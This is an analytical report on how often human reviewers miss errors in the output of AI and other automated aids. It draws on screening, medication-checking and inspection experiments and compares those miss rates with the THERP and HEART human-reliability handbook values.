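As with the prescribing software, people can miss many of an AI's errors and still do better with it than without it. If an AI fails to flag 10 of 100 cancers, then at the rates from Taib and colleagues, readers would find 7.1 of those 10 without AI and 3.9 with it. The AI makes up for that loss of 3.2 if it helps readers find 3.2 more of the other 90, an improvement of less than four percentage points. If it failed to flag 30, the loss would be 9.6, and readers would need to improve by about 14 points on the other 70.

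The best evidence that such a trade can work comes from a Swedish screening trial with nearly 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI rated each examination's risk and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Low- and intermediate-risk examinations went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

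| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion* gives the detection figures in the first row and also reports that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The system found more cancers without raising more false alarms, even though a cancer that the AI rated as low-risk would have had one reader instead of two.

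The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Women were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers. But the first two rows add up to 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without. The extra 1.2 per 1,000 are probably a mixture of cancers that would have appeared after the trial ended and cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers).

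Cancers found between screenings are a better measure of what the readers missed, and they were 12 percent less common with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

The trial does not give a miss rate for AI errors either. With AI, the screening programme failed to find 19.5 percent of the known cancers. The AI may have failed to flag some of these, and the radiologist then overlooked them, which counts as missing an AI error. In other cases, the AI may have flagged the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the flag. Gommers and colleagues compared two ways of working, so their results can justify choosing one over the other but don't show how often the radiologist catches the AI's errors.

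A more accurate AI does not always improve the result. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. The miss rate would not include such dismissals.

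## Finding how often people miss errors when no aid advises them

People miss many errors even when no machine has advised them, so a reviewer who misses 70 percent of an AI's errors does not necessarily trust the AI too much. Measured miss rates without an aid range from about 5 percent to more than 80 percent, and most are higher than THERP's checking-error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2.

### Nurses and pharmacists who check medicines

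Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises two studies of this practice by a team at Macquarie University in Australia. One is a randomised simulation in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals handled medicines containing planted errors. Each nurse worked alone and also in a pair whose members checked separately. Across both conditions, they had 640 opportunities to catch an error.

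| Nurses | Errors missed by one nurse | Errors missed by an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 22% |
| Less than five years' experience | 27% | 33% |
| More experienced | 37% | 18% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 34 percent figure is 29 to 39 percent, well above THERP's value of 0.1 (10 percent) for a check with written materials.

Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs. This figure describes one member of the pair, because the pair together missed fewer errors than a nurse working alone. If the first nurse in each pair caught 10 percent fewer errors than a lone nurse, the first caught about 60 percent of the errors and the second caught a little under half of the rest. THERP's miss probability of 0.5 for a second checker is therefore about right here, but its value for the first check is much too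 low.

Nurses on real wards rarely check doses independently. In the other study, observers followed 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 received one. For 3,296 doses, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the drug's name. Nurses skipped or did not complete the check for the remaining 231.

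The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. If the second nurse had caught nine errors in ten, as THERP's 0.1 implies, the double-checked doses should have had about seven per 100. The comparison isn't randomised, and the group without a full check is small. The researchers also counted departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions as errors, and a second nurse with the same habits as the first might not see these as wrong. Even so, a check that caught most errors would probably have made a visible difference.

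When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. A check may work better when a nurse has a reason to ask for it, although the doses they chose may also have been of a different kind from the rest.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies it reviewed reported whether the second check was independent.

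The best evidence for human checking comes from pharmacies. In *Independent Double Checks*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) lists two studies in which a second check caught 95 percent of errors, a miss rate of 0.05. In one of them, researchers planted errors in medicine carts and sample orders, so they knew the total. Workload and time on shift made no difference. Being able to compare a medicine directly with an order probably helped pharmacists catch errors.

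ISMP uses the 95 percent detection rate to calculate that an independent double-check can cut an error rate from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. That is a best case, since ISMP's own table includes much lower detection rates. In one simulation, nurses using a checklist missed 85 percent of wrong-patient errors, but only 20 percent when the checklist specifically told them to verify the patient's identity. A checklist therefore justifies using THERP's 0.1 only if it names the kind of error reviewers need to catch.

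The type of error matters as much as the checklist. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation in which emergency and intensive care nurses treated a patient with sepsis. Nurses checking alone missed 46 percent of wrong vials and 91 percent of wrong doses. Pairs doing a double-check missed no wrong vials, but still missed 67 percent of wrong doses. Nurses could spot a wrong vial from its label, but had to work out the correct dose from the patient's weight. The percentages are imprecise because only 21 pairs did the double-check.

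Hospital staff also missed many errors that required no calculation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, 37 percent missed an expired drug, 40 percent missed a mismatch between the patient's wristband and record, and 45 percent missed a drug of the wrong strength or form.

### Inspectors of parts, spreadsheets and code

Later research on inspection has not found much lower error rates than the old factory studies behind THERP. Sandia National Laboratories' *Visual inspection*, a 2012 review by See of research since the 1950s, found that error rates of 20 to 30 percent are common. In a later test for the same project, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They missed 15 percent of the defective parts and rejected 35 percent of the good ones.

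An inspector who rejects more parts will usually miss fewer defects, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the share of good parts rejected. An office reviewer who sent back 35 percent of good AI drafts would soon come under pressure to approve more drafts, and would probably then miss more errors.

Spreadsheets are more like the documents that AI systems prepare, because an error can be a wrong formula or assumption that looks normal on the page. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) collected nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. On average, the participants missed 40 percent of the errors.

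The average combines errors with very different detection rates. In one of the experiments, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10 percent of the developers found each of the three hardest errors, and fewer than 60 percent found even the simplest. None found all 14. In another experiment, people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but didn't catch more errors.

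Panko also reports that proofreaders missed 19 percent of simple spelling errors and 34 percent of more complex ones, and that programmers inspecting code alone missed 60 to 80 percent of errors. This is why software teams use several people in formal inspections.

These code studies date from 1978 to 1997, and modern developers have better tools, but the studies provide a baseline that the experiments with AI lack. If a developer read AI-written code without running it and missed 70 percent of the defects, this would not be evidence of automation bias, because developers in these studies missed about as many in code written by people.

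### The circuit-board experiment

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch measured how well people check when a machine has already inspected the same items. They recruited 44 students and excluded two, both from the group that worked with the machine. The students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The program blurred each picture except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, and recorded how much of the board the student uncovered and for how long.

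One group of students worked alone. The other received boards on which an industrial robot arm had supposedly found the defects and marked them in red. The researchers had chosen the marks in advance and told the students to look for anything the robot had missed.

Each of the four blocks of 80 pictures contained 24 defects. The robot marked all of them in the first three blocks and 19 in the last, so it found 94.8 percent overall. The researchers compared the two groups on the five defects it missed.

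| | Students working alone | Students following the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 22 | 20 |
| Average found out of five | 4.23 | 3.30 |
| Total found | 93 of 110 | 66 of 100 |
| Miss rate | 15% | 34% |

The totals assume that the researchers assigned 22 students to each group before the exclusions, an assumption that fits the averages exactly. Following the robot roughly doubled the miss rate, so a little under half of the misses would probably have happened anyway.

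The size of the increase is uncertain. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 1.8 defects out of five, or 2 to 35 percentage points. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold for significance.

Both groups searched faster as the session went on. They spent about 25 minutes on the first block, 20 on the second and 15 on each of the last two, so the time per picture fell from 19 to 11 seconds. The area they uncovered shrank slightly but stayed between 87.5 and 92 percent. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, although the statistical tests excluded the last block, in which the robot's misses occurred. The groups also rated their own effort, performance and sense of responsibility similarly.

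Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. If this is right, an organisation can't rely on the time spent on each document to show whether reviewers are still checking properly.

The experiment can't show whether attention declined gradually, because the robot marked every defect until the last block. The higher miss rate among students following the robot could come from trust in it, but also from rarity or lack of practice. They had gone through 240 pictures without an unmarked defect, and people tend to miss things that rarely occur. They had also had less practice at finding defects for themselves than the students working alone, who had been finding them throughout. Reviewers of a reliable AI are in the same position, so the higher miss rate is relevant to them whichever explanation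 is right.

### Hard-to-see errors and reduced effort

A checker may miss an error because it is hard to see, or because the checker looks less carefully after a person or machine has already checked. To separate these causes, a study has to give the same errors to people who check alone and to people who check second, as the circuit-board experiment does. Students working alone missed 15 percent of the defects, which shows how hard the defects were to see. Those who followed the robot missed 19 percentage points more, which shows the effect of following it.

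Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, used a similar design with human partners and a much harder task. Participants looked for the letter E in grainy images that imitated mammograms, under mild time pressure. One image in ten contained a target. In the second of two experiments, some people worked alone, some inspected first in a pair, and some inspected second and saw what they believed were their partner's marks. The marks were correct for three blocks and then stopped, leaving nine unmarked targets in the last block.

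| Group of 19 people | Targets missed in the last block | Average time per image | False alarms per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 64% | 7.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| First in a pair | 56% | 8.9 seconds | 3.8 |
| Second in a pair | 66% | 7.0 seconds | 0.4 |

People who inspected second missed 66 percent of the targets, almost the same share as people who worked alone. Nearly all of that 66 percent reflects how hard the targets were to find, though an analyst who saw only that figure could easily blame it on reliance on the partner. Miss rates did not differ statistically significantly among the three groups, but with 19 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect.

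The second inspectors did spend significantly less time per image than the first inspectors, and they raised fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. They may also have noticed that the marks had stopped, since they searched slightly more of each image in the last block. The robot in the circuit-board experiment still marked 19 of 24 defects when it began to fail, so its failures were harder to notice, and an AI that occasionally makes a mistake is more like this robot.

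Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews help explain when people reduce their effort. In a simulated chemical plant, participants checked product quality while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the results of a highly reliable first checker verified much less and missed more defects. When the first checker's results were hidden, the second checkers didn't reduce their effort. In another experiment, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but not when the colleague was less reliable.

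Checkers therefore seem most likely to make less effort when they can see the earlier result, have found it reliable and have other work to do. All three conditions are common when people review AI output. A reviewer can't avoid seeing a draft, but an organisation could hide an AI's recommendation until the reviewer has made a separate judgement.

People can also miss the same errors without relying on each other. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals missed 37 percent of the errors and groups missed 17 percent. If the three members' misses had been unrelated, they would together have missed only about 5 percent (0.37³).

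Members found no new errors in the group meetings and only combined the ones they had found alone. Reduced effort in the meetings can't explain most of the gap, because the members had already missed the same errors when they worked separately. Some errors were hard for nearly everyone to find, and adding reviewers with similar knowledge does little to catch them.

### Whether THERP is too optimistic about ordinary checking

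The table shows the main miss rates for people who had no automated advice and had not received another checker's results.

| Task | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Checking medicines in a pharmacy, from ISMP | 5% |
| Inspecting nuclear weapons parts | 15% |
| Proofreading for spelling errors, from Panko | 19% to 34% |
| Finding circuit-board defects in all four blocks, from Cymek and colleagues | 20% |
| Checking medicines in a simulation, from Westbrook's team | 34% |
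| Inspecting spreadsheets, from Panko | 40% |
| Finding rare letters in grainy images, from Cymek | About 60% |
| Inspecting code alone, from Panko | 60% to 80% |

THERP's 0.1 is too low for most of these tasks. The handbook gives it as a median, so about half of comparable tasks should have lower miss rates, but only the pharmacy check has one. A lack of written materials doesn't explain the difference, because the circuit-board students had a picture of a perfect board beside them and still missed one defect in five.

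The value of 0.2 is more realistic and is close to the miss rates for circuit boards and simple spelling errors. It is still too low for work that requires calculation, professional judgement or a search for rare errors. For an unaided reviewer doing such work, 0.35 is a better starting figure, with a range of about 0.15 to 0.8. An analyst could keep THERP's 0.1 for directly comparing two items, such as a label and an order, where the pharmacy studies suggest that even 0.05 is possible.

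The experiments may overstate how often people miss errors in ordinary work, because researchers tend to plant errors that are difficult enough to produce a useful result. They may also understate it, because participants know they are being studied and often have more errors to find than a reviewer at work. The nurses' simulation had 640 opportunities to catch an error in 1,160 doses, whereas a model that gets 5 percent of its drafts wrong would give a reviewer only 58 in the same number of drafts.

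## Comparing the experimental rates with the handbook values

Students in the flight experiment followed 65 percent of the aid's wrong instructions. That rate is 6.5 times THERP's value for a routine check with written materials, 4 times HEART's value for a complex task, and more than 1,600 times HEART's value for a very familiar task done by an expert. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the handbook entry used, the analyst has to decide which entry describes the students' task before concluding anything about the handbooks.

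Few researchers have made such comparisons. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) notes that research on human error probabilities usually ignores AI failure, and that the two are too rarely studied together. It adds that researchers still don't know how to quantify the risk of people and AI working together.

### Matching each rate to a handbook entry

An experimental rate can be compared with a handbook value only if both are calculated over the same kind of opportunity. THERP's checking values and the share of wrong instructions that people follow both cover only cases that contain an error, so an analyst can divide one by the other.

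The students who missed 41 percent of events when the aid was silent were monitoring displays rather than checking a piece of work for errors. They had to notice, without an alarm, that a gauge had entered its red zone. The 1980 draft of the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* has separate tables for monitoring displays, which cover an operator's initial audit, hourly scans afterwards, and cases with up to five abnormal displays at once. The handbook also treats meters with limit marks separately from other displays.

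The size of the gap depends on which entry the analyst chooses. The 41 percent miss rate of the students with an aid is about eight times an entry of 0.05 but only 1.4 times an entry of 0.3. None of the entries fits the flight task well, because hourly scanning is very different from handling about three events every two minutes while steering with a joystick. The students without an aid are a better comparison, because they watched the same gauges and did the same steering. They missed 3 percent of the same events.

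Mixing the two kinds of failure can make the gap look much larger than it is. The unaided students never received an instruction, so the 3 percent of silent events they missed doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong one. Dividing the 65 percent of wrong instructions that students with the aid followed by that 3 percent would wrongly suggest that the aid made people 22 times as likely to fail.

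HEART's task type for responding to a system command is an even worse match. It doesn't apply when the system is wrong, although it sounds like a description of a student obeying an aid. Dividing 65 percent by the task type's value of 0.00002 therefore gives a meaningless ratio of over 32,000.

When an aid fails to flag an error, the rate at which reviewers miss that error can sometimes be compared with a handbook's checking-error probability. In the circuit-board experiment, an unmarked defect was an error in the robot's finished work, so the students who looked for it were checkers in THERP's sense. The same applies to a lawyer who has to make sure that an AI's list of risky clauses is complete. If the lawyer is reading the contract anyway and the AI only adds warnings, the lawyer's own miss rate without the AI is the better comparison.

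The analyst also needs to choose the right checking entry. The students in the flight and prescribing experiments could consult accurate gauges or a drug reference, so 0.1 is a reasonable, if generous, match. People who solve puzzles or grade mammograms can compare the AI's answer only with their own judgement, so 0.2 fits better.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2006 report, *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, calls for this kind of care in choosing a whole method. For example, it says that an analyst who needs to identify why people fail shouldn't rely solely on a method that attributes every failure to a shortage of time. A checking table that doesn't mention advice is similarly limited for explaining why reviewers accept wrong advice.

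### Separating the aid's effect from ordinary misses

Some of the people who miss an error with an aid would have missed it anyway. Let *a* be the miss rate with the aid and *u* the miss rate without it. If the aid never helps anyone catch an error that it gets wrong, the misses with the aid consist of the share *u* that people would always have missed, plus some fraction *r* of the errors that they would have caught:

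*a* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *r*

Solving for *r* gives the share of otherwise catchable errors that people miss because of the aid:

*r* = (*a* − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u*)

For the silent events in the flight experiment, the corrected miss rate is (0.41 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03) = 0.39. The correction is small because the unaided students missed only 3% of these events. It makes a much bigger difference when the task is difficult.

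| Failure | With the aid (*a*) | Without it (*u*) | Catchable errors missed because of the aid (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent events in the flight experiment | 41% | 3% | 39% |
| False alerts in the prescribing experiment | 64% | 7% | 61% |
| Missing alerts in the prescribing experiment | 78% | 49% | 56% |
| Wrong chatbot answers to puzzles | 80% | 54% | 56% |
| Cancers that the AI did not flag | 61% | 29% | 45% |
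| Circuit-board defects that the robot did not mark | 34% | 15% | 22% |

The raw miss rate is higher for missing alerts than for false ones, but the corrected rate is lower, because students missed many dangerous medicines even without the software.

The puzzle figure is less certain than the others. The 80 percent comes only from people who chose to open the chatbot, while the 54 percent comes from everyone in a group that had no chatbot. If the people who opened it were worse at puzzles, some of the 56 percent is due to their ability rather than the chatbot.

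The formula fails when people do better with a wrong aid than without one, as the British screening readers did on wrongly flagged mammograms. It then gives a negative *r*. A share can't be negative, so this result is a sign that something else changed.

An analyst who wants to know whether a handbook value is too low should use the uncorrected rate, *a*. THERP's checking values include misses from all causes, so removing the ordinary misses from only the experimental rate would make the handbook look better than it is. The correction is useful for separating the effect of automation from the rest of the gap. In the circuit-board experiment, students who worked alone missed errors at 1.5 times the rate that THERP gives for a check with written materials. Following the robot multiplied that rate by another 2.2, which brought the total gap to 3.4.

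### Where the observed rates fall within THERP's bounds

A rate of 65 percent is far from 0.1, but THERP doesn't present 0.1 as exact. Its error factor of 5 implies a spread of true values, and the analyst can work out where in that spread an observed rate lies. If the values follow a lognormal distribution, their logarithms follow a normal one with this standard deviation:

σ = ln 5 ÷ 1.645 = 0.98

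The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution to its 95th percentile. The analyst then calculates how many standard deviations the observed rate is above the nominal value:

*z* = ln(observed rate ÷ nominal HEP) ÷ σ

With a nominal HEP of 0.1, the observed rate of 0.65 for wrong instructions in the flight experiment gives a *z* of ln(0.65 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 0.98 = 1.91, which puts it at about the 97th percentile. With a nominal HEP of 0.2, it is at the 89th. If the 41 percent rate for silent events were comparable to a checking entry, it would be at the 93rd percentile for a nominal HEP of 0.1 and the 77th for 0.2.

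The table applies the calculation to the rates that do belong there, using the closest THERP entry for each.

| Experiment | Miss rate | Closest THERP value | Ratio | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis, from Bahner and colleagues | 75% | 0.1 | 7.5 | 98th |
| Flight, wrong instructions | 65% | 0.1 | 6.5 | 97th |
| Prescribing, false alerts | 64% | 0.1 | 6.4 | 97th |
| Circuit boards, defects the robot missed | 34% | 0.1 | 3.4 | 89th |
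| Fault diagnosis, from Manzey and colleagues | 21% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 78th |
| Puzzles, wrong chatbot answers | 80% | 0.2 | 4.0 | 92nd |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | At most 54.5% | 0.2 | At most 2.7 | At most 85th |
| Transcribed clinical notes | About 12% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 30th |

Individually, most of these rates are compatible with THERP. A rate at the 89th percentile is unusual but not alarming, and an analyst who examines enough tasks should occasionally see one even at the 97th.

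As a group, the rates are harder to reconcile with the value of 0.1. Three of the five rates comparable with it exceed its upper bound of 0.5, which only one task in 20 should do. If the five tasks were independent and typical, three or more would exceed the bound in about one in 900 such sets. However, two of them used the same simulator, so they are not all independent, and they are not typical because psychologists tend to choose tasks on which they expect people to fail. The result is therefore much less improbable than one in 900, but it still suggests that 0.1 is too low for people who receive wrong advice.

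Sampling error is also a poor explanation. Allowing for differences between students, the rate in the flight experiment could be as low as 56 percent, still above the upper bound. Only one of the five results, the lower of the two for fault diagnosis, could easily differ from 0.1 by chance, because it comes from just 24 people.

No experimental miss rate could exceed the upper bound on THERP's value of 0.2, because that bound is 1. The range from 0.04 to 1 covers both a reviewer who misses one error in 25 and one who misses every error, so it gives the analyst very little information. In practice, most analysts will use 0.2 in their calculations, and if the actual miss rate were 80 percent, four times as many errors would get through as they predicted.

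HEART's original bounds for a complex task, 0.12 to 0.28, exclude both the circuit-board and flight results. The wider range from Bell and Williams, 0.05 to 0.6, includes the circuit-board result but narrowly excludes the flight result of 65 percent.

### How the size of the gap depends on the entry

The next table divides four observed rates by a wider range of handbook values, including some that an analyst should not use for a reviewer. The rates are for transcribed notes, circuit boards, wrong flight instructions and wrong chatbot answers.

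| Handbook value | 12% | 34% | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP, routine check without written materials (0.2) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| THERP, routine check with written materials (0.1) | 1.2 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| THERP, check with active participation (0.01) | 12 | 34 | 65 | 80 |
| HEART, complex task (0.16) | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5 |
| HEART, routine and highly practised task (0.02) | 6 | 17 | 33 | 40 |
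| HEART, following procedures with some checking (0.003) | 40 | 113 | 217 | 267 |
| HEART, very familiar task done by an expert (0.0004) | 300 | 850 | 1,625 | 2,000 |

The observed rates range from slightly below the most defensible handbook values to eight times those values. They are usually more than a hundred times the most favourable HEART values.

HEART's values may still be right for the tasks they describe, despite these large ratios. An expert who does a very familiar job under ideal conditions may well fail only four times in 10,000. The ratio of 1,625 is how much the estimate would be off if an analyst used that expert's failure rate for a person reading an AI's advice. An analyst who picked 0.003 because its description mentions checking would expect 0.15 misses among 50 wrong drafts, but a miss rate of 65 percent would produce about 33.

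The ratio of 65 for active participation has a similar explanation, because that entry applies to checkers who repeat part of the work. The fault-diagnosis experiments suggest that 0.01 could be optimistic even for reviewers who look at the evidence, since some people opened all the readings and still followed the aid. However, too few people were involved to estimate a replacement value.

THERP's ordinary checking values are too low by a factor of a few when a person receives wrong advice. Using an unsuitable entry can increase that error by a further factor of ten or a hundred, and better data in the handbook would not prevent this.

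### Whether the comparison is fair

A defender of the handbooks could object that it is unfair to compare an unadjusted nominal HEP with error rates from people doing several tasks at once, because the nominal value is only a starting point. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, Kelly and Boring (2009) teach analysts to multiply nominal values by factors for stress, complexity, training and other conditions.

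The experiments with an unaided group largely rule out this objection. In the flight experiment, students with and without the aid used the same joystick and gauges and were equally inexperienced. An adjustment for workload or inexperience would raise the expected rate equally for both groups, so it can't explain why the aided group missed 41 percent of the silent events and the unaided group 3 percent. Only an adjustment for the aid itself could explain the difference, and neither THERP's checking table nor HEART's list of conditions includes one.

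HEART's multiplier of 4 for misperception of risk, applied in full to the complex task, raises the HEP from 0.16 to 0.64, which happens to be almost exactly the rate at which students followed wrong instructions. But those students did not think the aid was safer than it was, so the condition doesn't describe what went wrong. The match also depends on the task type, since the same multiplier raises the routine task's HEP from 0.02 to only 0.08.

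SPAR-H, a later method that the US regulator uses for quick assessments, does better on this point. It starts from an HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do. Bell and Holroyd describe this value as a calibration against other methods. In the table that Kelly and Boring reproduce, a missing or misleading display multiplies the HEP by 50, giving 0.5. A wrong AI output on the reviewer's screen is arguably a misleading display, and 0.5 is close to the observed rates. Human reliability analysis therefore already includes the idea that people fail about half the time when their information misleads them, although THERP's table for checkers leaves it out.

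The analyst's starting values may also improve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has compiled newer human error data to support the IDHEAS-ECA method and intends to add to it as more studies appear. Better data on ordinary tasks would help with the part of the gap unrelated to automation.

The comparison can also be criticized for its participants. Most were students, and mistakes would have harmed nobody, whereas THERP assumes qualified staff with at least six months in the job. The difference in experience matters because THERP gives novices and experienced staff separate error probabilities under different levels of stress.

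Experience and incentives reduce the miss rate. In one experiment, the failure rate on wrong suggestions was about a third lower among very experienced radiologists than among inexperienced ones. In another, pay and immediate feedback reduced the share of wrong chatbot answers that people accepted by a little over a quarter. If both reductions applied to the students in the flight experiment, their rate would fall from 65 to about 32 percent. This calculation is crude because nobody has shown that the two effects multiply or that they carry over from radiology and puzzles to flying. It suggests that inexperience and weak incentives could account for about half of the observed rate, and that the remaining rate would still be about three times the handbook value of 0.1.

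Airline pilots and experienced screening readers both failed most of the time when their aid was wrong, which also weakens the idea that competent people would check properly.

Watson and Sides argue that managers tend to see checking as simple, so when a check fails they blame the checker's competence or attitude and overlook the design of the task. One design fault they list is that the first person passes specific information to the second before the second check, so the second person forms a false expectation and misses the error. Most AI review has this fault, however experienced the reviewer is, because the reviewer reads the AI's answer before forming an opinion.

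The high error rates in the experiments make people more alert than they would be at work. The chatbot and the prescribing software were wrong about half the time, and the aid in the flight experiment failed on 12 of 100 events. Reviewers of a model that gets 5 percent of its drafts wrong are reminded less often that it can fail.

FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes research on security guards in which participants watched several cameras in a simulation of video surveillance. When only two threats appeared in two hours, participants missed about 45 percent of them, even though the threats were obvious once noticed. This is a monitoring task, so the figure shouldn't be compared directly with THERP's checking values. But if rarity alone makes people miss nearly half of all obvious events, experiments with frequent AI errors probably understate how many errors a reviewer misses in ordinary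 work.

There is no good way to estimate the combined effect of these influences. Inexperience, low stakes and divided attention raise the experimental rates, while frequent errors and the knowledge of being in a study lower them. Correcting for them all would bring the typical rate for wrong advice down to 0.2 only if together they inflated it by a factor of three or more, and the available evidence gives no reason to expect that.

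### What it means to be accurate within a factor of ten

One defence of THERP is that human reliability analysts often count a prediction as good if it is within a factor of 10 of the true value. By that standard, THERP's 0.1 is a good prediction of an experimental rate of 65 percent.

This standard comes with evidence, chiefly the 1997 test in which Kirwan and colleagues had 30 practitioners estimate the HEPs of 30 tasks. The third method, alongside THERP and HEART, was JHEDI, a proprietary technique for making quick estimates in the nuclear industry. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, which applies HEART to the administration of drugs, summarises the results:

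| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Practitioners whose estimates correlated significantly with the true values | 23 of 30 |
| Estimates within a factor of 10 of the true value, average | 72% |
| Lowest and highest share within a factor of 10 | 60% and 87% |
| Highest share for HEART | 76.67% |

On average, about 22 of a practitioner's 30 estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true probability. The best HEART result corresponds to 23 of 30. Bell and Holroyd mention two other validation studies, from 1988 and 2000, with similar results. This performance is respectable for events whose probabilities differ by factors of thousands, although seven of the 30 practitioners produced estimates with no significant relation to the true probabilities.

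The standard can't show whether 0.1 is too optimistic for a reviewer. No probability is higher than 1, so an estimate of 0.1 meets the standard however badly the reviewer performs, even if they approve every output without reading it.

The effect of a miss rate ten times higher than the analyst assumed also depends on the assumed rate. The table compares how many errors the analyst expects a review to catch with how many it would catch at the higher rate.

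| Estimated miss rate | Errors the analyst expects the review to catch | Errors it catches if the true rate is ten times higher | Misses among 50 wrong outputs, expected and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.05 and 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 0.5 and 5 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 5 and 50 |

The number of misses rises tenfold in every row, and in a nuclear plant a tenfold rise in a rare failure can be serious. But at 0.001 the review still catches 99 errors in 100 after the correction, so an organisation would be right to keep it. At 0.1, the same correction means the review catches no errors. The organisation would be paying for a review that gives no protection, and perhaps accepting a less accurate model because it relies on that review.

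The actual gap for wrong advice is less than tenfold, but its effect is similar. If the true miss rate is 65 percent instead of 10 percent, the review catches 35 errors in 100 instead of 90. An analyst who looks only at the ratio of 6.5 would call the estimate acceptably accurate, but a manager who had relied on the review probably would not.

Later tests of human reliability methods don't settle whether the handbooks' checking-error probabilities are accurate. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* is part of a series on two large studies, one international and one American, that compared predictions with what reactor crews did in simulated accidents. Observing real crews is a stronger test than asking practitioners to estimate known probabilities, but these crews were operating a plant, not checking finished work for errors. None of the nine teams that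 made predictions in the American study used HEART.

THERP's value is far from cautious for AI review. Analysts often start an assessment with screening values, which they deliberately set too high so that no important failure drops out of the analysis. For operators' actions after an accident has begun, Kelly and Boring teach that no single screening value should be below 0.1 and that the joint probability of several failures should never be below 0.05. For a trained operator following an emergency procedure, 0.1 is pessimistic. But all eight of the miss rates matched with THERP's checking entries are above 0.1, and seven are above 0.2. An analyst who gives a reviewer of AI output a miss rate of 0.1 as a safe overestimate is therefore more likely to be underestimating it.

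## Correcting the handbook value for a reviewer who relies on the AI

An analyst who has to use THERP or HEART can raise the handbook value to allow for the reviewer's reliance on the AI. Both methods leave the analyst so many choices that almost any result is possible, so a result near the experimental rates is not enough to justify a correction. The correction should also work for both easy and hard tasks, and two analysts who use it to assess the same review should get similar results.

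In THERP, the analyst would correct the handbook value using dependence, the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely. When a reviewer checks AI output, the first failure is the model's error and the second is the reviewer's miss. Swain and Guttmann's value of 0.5 for a second checker already includes dependence.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. In these equations, *N* is the probability that the checker would miss the error if the first failure had no influence.

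| Dependence | Equation | *N* = 0.1 | *N* = 0.2 | *N* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five equations have the same form:

corrected miss rate = *N* + (1 − *N*) × *d*

Dependence makes the checker miss a fraction *d* of the errors they would otherwise have caught, where *d* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1, depending on the level of dependence. With *N* = 0.1 and high dependence (*d* = 1/2), the checker misses 10 errors in 100 anyway and half of the other 90, for a total of 55.

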